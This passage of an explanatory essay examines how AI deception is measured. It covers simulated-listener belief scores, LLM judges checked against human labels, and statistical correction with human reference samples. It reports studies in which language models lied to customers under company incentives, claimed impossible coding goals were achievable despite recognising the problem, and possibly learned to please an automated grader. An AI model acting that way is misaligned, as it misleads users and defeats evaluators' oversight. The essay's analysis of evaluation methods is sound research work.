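A simulated listener can also catch deception that contains no false statement. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who wants a touchscreen asks about a laptop that doesn't have one. The support agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel" without answering the question. The deception count is zero, but the customer comes away believing the laptop has a touchscreen.

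### Belief misalignment step by step

The score compares the listener's errors before and after the conversation. Write φᵢ for the truth about feature i (1 if the house has it, 0 if it doesn't), bᵢ for the listener's belief about it, and n for the number of messages from the speaker. Then

belief misalignment = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ before|).

A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. For example, a buyer might start with no idea about any of the five features, so that each belief is 0.5, and then hear four messages from the seller.

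| Feature | Truth | Belief before | Belief after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large house | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Garage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Quiet neighborhood | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Basement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Backyard | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The buyer's total error falls from 2.5 to 2.2, so the score is −0.3 / 4 = −0.075. By this measure, the seller left the buyer slightly better informed, because the true statements about the size and the neighborhood outweighed the false ones. But the buyer now thinks the house probably has a garage and a basement, and it has neither.

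Consumer law doesn't let a seller offset a lie about the garage with honesty about the neighborhood. A score closer to the law would add up only the errors that grew, which gives 0.5 here before dividing by the number of messages. It would also count only the features that matter to the buyer. If this buyer cares only about the garage, the total is 0.3. Abdulhai and colleagues already assign each buyer a list of wanted features, so they could calculate this score from their existing data.

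Dividing by the number of messages also rewards padding. A seller who creates the same false belief over eight messages instead of four gets half the score. The formula also subtracts the errors that the listener started with, so a speaker scores zero for leaving a false belief in place, as the FTC's car dealer does by saying nothing about a nearly new car's earlier use.

The researchers also kept the features unrelated, so that learning about one would not help the buyer infer another. This excludes cases like their example of a seller who truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, leading the buyer to wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. Implied claims like the one on the Listerine label often mislead in this way.

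### Whether the simulated beliefs are believable

The score is only as accurate as the simulated listener, and the human ratings don't test the listener directly. Abdulhai and colleagues compared their scores with people's ratings of how deceptive the conversations were, not with what people came to believe after reading them.

The paper's worked examples give some reason for doubt. In one, a charity worker talks to a simulated donor about a planned kitchen in Kenya in six of seven messages. The worker never mentions that the charity lacks the ten-person team the donor imagines, or that it hasn't yet helped 100 children. The score is 0.25, and the researchers present this as deception by omission that the measure caught. But according to the listed beliefs, the donor was already wrong about the team and the children before the worker said anything, so neither error adds to the score. The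 score is positive because the donor came to believe, falsely, that the charity had high administrative costs, and also stopped believing in the kitchen, which the worker had described truthfully throughout.

The nutrition example has a similar problem. The nutritionist's first reply is only about protein, yet the simulated patient immediately drops three beliefs about carbohydrates, hydration and exercise that the example treats as correct. The patient's new beliefs are identical to their list of preferences. The model may have confused what the patient wanted to do with what they thought would work.

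It's also unclear what information the model standing in for the listener had. The main text describes a separate model that has only the conversation and the listener's private information. But according to the appendix, the judge estimates the listener's beliefs, and the researchers state elsewhere that they give the judge the true facts for every measure. A model that has been told there is no garage is a poor stand-in for a buyer who doesn't know that.

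A deception score should rise when the prompt tells a model to lie. On the house task, five of the eight models scored lower when told to lie than when told to be honest. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. The researchers suggest that the models may overcorrect, much as people who try to suppress a thought can end up dwelling on it, but an error in the measure seems at least as likely.

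The published scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores on the house task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a buyer whose beliefs got neither better nor worse would score 0.67. The average on that task was 0.42, which would mean the average buyer ended up better informed. The researchers still treat such averages as levels of deception. Their headline finding that models deceive in about 26% of their messages matches the average deception count, which comes from the informed grader rather than the listener.

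In the paper's most practical result, the researchers trained a small Llama model to keep belief misalignment low and reported 77.6% less deception than in the standard instruction-tuned version, based on scores of 0.11 and 0.49. That percentage means little if a score of zero doesn't mean zero deception. They also used the same score for training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to talk in ways that suit the simulated buyer. A developer who trains a model against an automated grader needs a separate test, preferably with people.

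### How closely informed graders match people

Informed graders have a better record. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano look for deception in other models' answers and compared its labels with those of student volunteers. Excluding answers they found unclear, the volunteers agreed with 94% of the model's deception flags, and the model caught 89% of the answers they called deceptive. Its F1 score for deceptive answers, a kind of average of these two shares, was 0.916.

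A grader this accurate can still greatly overestimate the deception rate when deception is rare. The reported figures imply that about two-thirds of the answers in the comparison were deceptive by people's labels. The model wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. If a developer used the same grader on 1,000 answers, 50 of them deceptive, it would catch about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 108 of the other 950. The developer would report a deception rate of 15%, three times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers would not be deceptive.

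An automated grader's errors can also run in one direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studies a related problem, models that agree with users when they shouldn't. Three of its authors labeled 299 answers, and the grader agreed with the human majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the grader flagged 155 answers and the human majority flagged 131, and the reported figures imply that the grader flagged all 24 answers on which they disagreed.

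The automated grader in *Beyond Belief* (2026), which studies how misinformation affects models' answers, was too lenient. The main comparison of harmful replies was statistically significant with human grades (p = 0.008) but not with automated ones (p = 0.12). The researchers left the automated grades out of their results because they consider it circular for a language model to grade language models. This objection is too broad, since people can check a grader's labels, but they need to check how often it flags replies as well as how often it agrees with human graders.

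People disagree about deception, so a model judge can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other. *Lies We Can See* (2026) measures both kinds of agreement on logs of games in which a model plays an imposter. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79, and people agreed with the model judge at 0.71, so the judge matched people nearly as well as a second person did.

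How closely experts agree on what is deceptive varies by subject. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labeled 600 scenarios from DeceptionBench, whose original labels came from a model and had no human labels to check them against. The experts agreed closely in most fields, but in education their kappa for the models' answers was only 0.55, because it is hard to tell a teacher's simplification from deliberate vagueness. A developer of a tutoring chatbot would have to decide what counts as deception before any grader could measure it.

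### When the judge changes

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests 18 models as customer service agents. In a typical case, a customer has a right to a refund on their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to confirm that it can correctly identify what the customer is entitled to. They then give it the company's incentive, sometimes with an instruction to lie, and have it talk to a simulated customer. GPT-5.1 then grades the conversation using the policy and the customer's record. It must quote any false claim, and software confirms that the quote appears in the transcript.

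The researchers tested five candidate judges against human labels for 60 conversations, in two sets of 30. They chose GPT-5.1, then had the other four regrade conversations from three of the models. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels (kappa) and how much using it changed the reported deception rate, in percentage points.

| Judge | Kappa, first set | Kappa, second set | Average shift | Largest shift |
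|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6.8 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 6.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 14.6 |

A shift of 3 to 7 points is enough to reorder models with similar lying rates. For example, when models had only an incentive to lie and faced the least trusting customer, Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% of cases and Gemma 3 in 33%. A shift that small can't explain the difference between GPT-5.5, which never lied in that setting, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lied in 53% of cases. Under every judge, models lied more often when the prompt told them to, and their lies worked better on trusting customers.

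Sixty labels are too few to rank the judges. The researchers rejected Gemini 2.5 Flash because its kappa on the first set was below their minimum of 0.70, although it matched the human labels perfectly on the second. Its deception rates were still the closest to GPT-5.1's.

Judges can disagree far more than this. Asad and colleagues had four models grade the same 600 answers using the same instructions. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from a kappa of 0.80 down to 0.39, the latter between their own grader and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

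Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also chose their judge by comparing candidates with people in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, which tests deception in software engineering. Kimi K2.6 matched the final human labels on 94 of 100 answers, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 89 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 88. Kimi was also one of the seven models tested, but any leniency toward its own answers wasn't obvious, since its deception rates were among the highest. A more practical concern is that the researchers used the same 100 labels to pick the judge and to measure its agreement with people. Choosing the best of three similar scores this way tends to slightly overstate that agreement. Checking the chosen judge against a new set of labels would have solved this.

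Results from a simulated listener can be even more sensitive, because the researcher decides how gullible the listener is. KnownLieBench sets its simulated customer's initial trust to high, medium or low. Among the 11 models that lied most readily under the incentive alone, the deception rate stayed near 38% at every level of trust, but their lies succeeded 18% of the time with the least trusting customer and 58% with the most trusting one. Courts distinguish between a reasonable consumer and the least sophisticated one for much the same reason, and here the researcher makes that choice in a few lines of a prompt.

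### Facts and reasoning that users never see

If an informed grader judges that a chatbot deceives in 40% of conversations, the share of users who come away with a false belief could be higher or lower. Some users will see through a false claim, while others will form false beliefs from answers that the grader passed as accurate. In KnownLieBench, the least trusting simulated customers, who could look up the policy, caught about 72% of the lies that those 11 models told without being instructed to lie. The vigilance of simulated customers is weak evidence about real ones, but the result shows how far the rate of false beliefs can differ from the rate of deception that a grader finds.

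Checking the grader against people doesn't show what ordinary readers would believe if those people see what the grader sees. The human labelers for KnownLieBench had the relevant policy facts. Those in the study by Asad and colleagues also read the model's reasoning, which the researchers marked as unavailable to end users. Good agreement in these studies is evidence that a model can replace an informed human grader.

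Access to the model's reasoning also changes what the deception rate measures. In half of SWE-DeceptionBench, the user makes an impossible demand, such as proof from a limited set of tests that a system has no defects. The judge reads both the model's reasoning and its answer. It labels the answer deceptive if the model recognized the problem in its reasoning but still presented the goal as achievable. If the model never noticed the problem, the judge records a hallucination or a failure of ability. Without any added reward or pressure, the judge labeled 49.9% of answers deceptive and attributed 2.0% to hallucination or lack of ability.

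A user who sees only the answer could be equally misled in both cases. The FTC's approach doesn't require intent, so the more relevant figure would be closer to the two groups combined. Fraud requires guilty knowledge, so the model's written reasoning could matter a great deal, as internal emails do in a case against a company. But a court would need some assurance that this reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

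In the other half of SWE-DeceptionBench, the user asks for help deceiving someone else, for example by writing a report that a failed software deployment succeeded. The judge counts any substantive help as deception, even if the model adds a warning, and the resulting deception rate was 64.3%. Because the user in these cases knows the truth, this rate measures complicity and can't sensibly be added to a rate of misled users.

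The definition of a lie can affect the measured deception rate as much as the choice of judge. In about a third of the KnownLieBench conversations where an agent lied without being instructed to, it also told the customer at some point about the remedy they were entitled to. If those conversations are not counted as deceptive, the deception rate falls from 21.9% to 14.7%, a larger change than switching judges made on average.

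A deception rate also treats every deceptive answer as equally harmful, although some are much more persuasive than others. Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of deceptive answers to the same question and asked which was more likely to influence them. Excluding ties, readers picked the answer the model had reported being more willing to defend in 37 of 47 comparisons (78%, by the researchers' figure). The two answers in each pair came from different versions of a model, so some other difference in the writing may have influenced readers. Still, two chatbots with the same deception rate could mislead very different numbers of people.

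Developers who want to know how many users a chatbot misleads could test it much as an expert tests an advertisement. They would show people only the conversation and ask what they believe, for instance whether a house has a garage. A control group would read a version with the false or evasive messages corrected. Developers could then give the same conversations to a simulated listener and check whether its answers match people's for each feature of the house. They should also compare the results across groups of people, since models' harm ratings fit some groups better than others.

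## Checking and correcting simulated ratings with a human sample

Human ratings are expensive, while another thousand runs of a model cost very little. A developer who doubts a model's grade may therefore be tempted to run it again and average the results, but averaging removes only part of the error. If a model's runs scatter with standard deviation σ around a value b points away from people's average, the expected squared error of an average over k runs is

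b² + σ²/k.

Suppose people's ratings of how misleading an advertisement is average 5, while the model's runs average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A single run has an expected squared error of 3.25. Averaging a hundred runs reduces it to 2.26, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.25. The extra runs shrink the margin of error around the wrong answer, which makes it look more trustworthy.

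### Consistent and wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately in two judges small enough to run on a personal computer. Each judge scored 300 chatbot answers for quality from 0 to 100, three times, using the same scoring guide. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
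| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average lean, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA's ratings were more consistent but less accurate. Its scores for an answer typically varied by about 0.3 points between runs, so any number of reruns would remove almost none of its 27.7-point error.

The two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, more closely than either did with people, and both were too generous, so adding a second judge would not have exposed the problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation systems either treat a judge's output as the truth or combine several runs or prompts without modeling the judge's errors.

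Both judges are much weaker than the ones developers now use, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The human raters also agreed far more closely than researchers find on harm or deception, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. Disagreement among people therefore can't explain the judges' errors here, though it would explain some errors in most legal uses. A stronger judge might well have done better, but researchers could not have established that from its consistency alone.

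### Adding the average difference

A developer can keep the cheap model ratings and still correct their bias. The model rates everything, people rate a random part, and the developer uses that part to measure how far off the model is. Machine learning researchers call this *prediction-powered inference*. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average it is the same formula that survey statisticians published in 1976:

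corrected estimate = model's average over all items + average of (human rating − model rating) over the items people rated.

The *human reference sample* is the set of items that people rate. Suppose a model checks 10,000 chatbot outputs and flags 30% as misleading. People and the model then both rate a separate random sample of 400 outputs.

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
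| People flag | 92 | 52 | 144 |
| People pass | 20 | 236 | 256 |
| Total | 112 | 288 | 400 |

People flag 36% of the sample and the model flags 28%, a difference of 8 points. Adding this to the 30% that the model flags in the full set gives a corrected rate of 38%. This is higher than people's 36% because the model flags a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that misleading outputs happened to be slightly less common in the sample.

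The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary from item to item. The difference is +1 for the 52 outputs that only people flagged, −1 for the 20 that only the model flagged, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 72/400 − 0.08² = 0.1736. The variance of the model's own flags is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance of the corrected rate is therefore

0.1736/400 + 0.21/10,000 ≈ 0.000455.

The square root is about 2.1 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.2 points. The 400 human ratings alone would have given 36%, plus or minus 4.7 points. The uncorrected 30% would have had a margin of only 0.9 points, even though it was about 8 points too low.

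### Why the gain is small

The 10,000 model ratings cut the margin from 4.7 points to 4.2, which is the same improvement as adding about 106 human ratings to the original 400. Having the model rate a million outputs would only cut the margin to 4.1 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 72 outputs on which people and the model disagreed.

Even a large bias can be corrected if it is consistent. If a model always rated advertisements exactly two points below people, a few human ratings would reveal the gap and the correction would be perfect. Unpredictable errors are more harmful because they widen the margin of error. If people had flagged 36 outputs that the model did not, and the model had flagged 4 that people did not, the average difference would still be 8 points, but the margin would shrink to 3.1 points, about the same as with 900 human ratings.

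A refined version of the method gives the model less weight when its ratings are less informative. It starts from the human average and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the model's average on all outputs and its average on the sample. The best λ is approximately the covariance between human and model ratings divided by the variance of the model's ratings, which is 0.64 here. The estimate is then 36 + 0.64 × 2 = 37.3%, plus or minus 3.8 points, about as precise as an estimate from 610 human ratings alone.

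With enough data, this tuned version never needs more human ratings than a study using people alone (*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, 2026). The simple version can do worse than human ratings alone. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show that this happens when people rate only a small share of the items and the variance of the model's ratings is more than twice their covariance with people's ratings. They also cite a result for small samples of normally distributed data, where even the tuned version helps only if the correlation between model and human ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human ratings. With 25 human ratings, that threshold is about 0.21.

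Even in large samples, tuning can reduce the variance by at most the square of the correlation, which is 36% in the worked example. For Tiwari's two judges, the limits would be about 8% and 12%.

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply the method to studies of people. The model predicts each real participant's answer from a profile of that person. It also predicts answers for many other profiles drawn from the same population. The simulated answers only add precision to estimates that still treat the real answers as the standard. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that in one application to moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 real ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 real ones. They also cite gains of up to 14% on two large social surveys.

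Part of the reason is that people's answers vary in ways no profile can predict, and the same person may answer the same question differently a month later. Hullman and colleagues expect models to help more when they label texts, where human raters usually disagree less. So the method should help a developer grading chatbot outputs more than it helps a lawyer simulating shoppers.

### What the correction requires

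The human reference sample has to be random. If people check only the outputs that the model flagged, because those look most important, they miss the misleading outputs that it passed. In the worked example, they would miss 52 of these. They would confirm 92 of the 112 flags, and the developer would lower the estimate from 30% to about 25%, moving it further from the truth. The sampling can still favor some outputs if the developer knows each one's chance of selection and weights the ratings accordingly. Mozer recommends a survey rule from 1934 that puts more human effort where the model's errors vary most.

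The model must also not have learned from the human reference sample. If a developer trains the model on 400 human ratings and then measures its errors on the same 400, the errors will look too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes margins of error too narrow.

The raters have to come from the audience the legal question is about, because the correction moves the model's estimate toward the raters' own judgments. Ratings from 400 law students would give a fairly precise estimate of what law students find misleading. If the raters see facts that were hidden from users, the corrected figure reflects the judgments of informed graders. The number of raters also matters, because if one person rates all 400 outputs, the margin of error accounts for the choice of outputs but not for the chance that another reader would have been stricter.

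Each subgroup needs enough human ratings of its own. If 48 of the 400 ratings come from people over 65, the corrected rate for that group has a margin of error of about 12 points, even if the model's errors vary no more for them than for everyone else. Applying the overall correction to the group would avoid the wide margin but could leave its estimate biased.

Mozer proves that a pooled correction has the same defect in experiments. Arbel's shopper scenario illustrates it. The models' consent ratings were 1.60 points below people's after the essential lie and 2.30 points below after the material lie. Adding the average gap of 1.95 to both would make the overall level about right, but the difference between the two lies would still be about 0.34 points, compared with 1.04 for people. Correcting each version separately would fix this, but collecting more human ratings would not. *Introduction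 to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) introduces free software for experiments that combine people with model predictions.

Even highly accurate simulated ratings need such care. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model labeled 90% of items correctly, but its errors depended on other variables in the analysis. The resulting estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

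A correction can also become outdated when the model doing the rating changes, and Mozer warns that companies often update their models without notice. If the old version rated the 400 sampled outputs and the new one rated the other 10,000, the measured difference between model and human ratings applies to the old version. This is easy to fix if the outputs are of the same kind, because the new version can rate the same 400 and the human ratings remain valid. But if a chatbot starts selling insurance instead of houses, it makes new kinds of claims, and people have to rate a sample of those.

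### How much the analyst's choices matter

Anyone who simulates respondents has to choose a model, a prompt, a temperature and the personal details to include. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tried 252 combinations of these choices on data from 85 real people, who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.26 among the real participants, but at anywhere from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones, depending on the combination.

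Small changes altered the result. With the temperature set to 1, GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, close to the human figure. At 1.5 it gave −0.18, and at 0.5 it gave zero. Cummins also reran one of the studies in which Argyle and colleagues simulated American voters, using 66 combinations on 500 of the survey's respondents. Among the 53 combinations that produced usable results, the match between simulated and real patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study.

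Researchers can't safely copy settings that worked for someone else, since combinations that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Testing the settings on a few people first may not help either. Cummins split the 85 participants in half and found the settings that best matched one half, with an error of 0.003. On the other half, the same settings gave a correlation of −0.02, compared with the human figure of 0.36. The procedure worked much better with the 500 survey respondents, so the small sample may explain most of the first failure.

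Labeling texts leaves similar room for error. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 models redo 37 labeling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The error rate could be much higher if an analyst chose the model and prompt to get a particular answer. Some combination of the two produced a statistically significant effect in 94.4% of cases where human labels showed none, and reversed the effect in 68.3% of cases where there was a real one.

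Baumann and colleagues found that such manipulation is almost impossible to detect afterward, which is the best reason to fix the choices in advance. They and Cummins recommend *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly record their model, prompt and settings before seeing any results. Cummins also recommends specifying the human benchmark and the measure of success, and reporting how the result changes under other reasonable choices. In a lawsuit, the two sides could exchange these details before either runs the simulation.

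A human reference sample removes much of this freedom. After correction, a bad prompt widens the margin of error but doesn't push the estimate in the direction the analyst wants, as long as the analyst chose the prompt without looking at those human ratings. However, the study may then be too small to detect an effect. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

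### Matching the evidence to the use

Using a model only to flag likely problems requires the least evidence, because people will check what it flags. In the worked example, people agreed with 82% of the model's flags, so reviewing them would be worth a compliance team's time. But the team could not assume the other outputs were safe, since people found 18% of those misleading. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses*, reach a similar conclusion about models that interpret interviews. They found that a model judge ranked models roughly as people did but was unreliable on individual passages with nuanced or non-literal meanings. They recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models.

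Simulated experiments can suggest hypotheses in the same way, but they produce many false positives. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

When a judge ranks two versions of a chatbot, its bias cancels out only if it is the same for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the bias differed, using exam questions with known answers. In biology, a Gemma model was 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

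One common correction made the ranking even worse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate two properties of the judge from human labels: its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of other cases it passes. The corrected rate is

(flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the worked example, the sensitivity is 92/144, or 64%, and the specificity is 236/256, or 92%, which gives a corrected rate of about 39.6%. A judge's error rates might stay the same when the share of misleading outputs changes, which would let a developer reuse one set of human labels. But when Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind. For a poor judge, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates.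 Correcting each model separately with the tuned method put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. A developer who wants to claim that a new version is less deceptive therefore needs people to rate outputs from both versions, and a judge that is reasonably accurate on each.

A claim about a rate, such as "38% of outputs are misleading", needs a random human reference sample from the right audience and a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the correction. A regulator with a 35% limit could not be confident that this chatbot exceeded it, because the interval is about 34% to 42%.

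An average correction can't decide a single case, because knowing that the share of outputs the model flags is 8 percentage points too low can't show whether it was wrong about a particular output. The model disagreed with people on 18% of the sample. If the case is about one advertisement, the relevant sample is a group of consumers who have seen that advertisement. Simulated consumers could be added through a mixed-subjects design, but at the gains researchers have reported, they would make a survey of 400 people about as informative as one of 450. Surveying 50 more people would probably be easier than defending the simulation in court.
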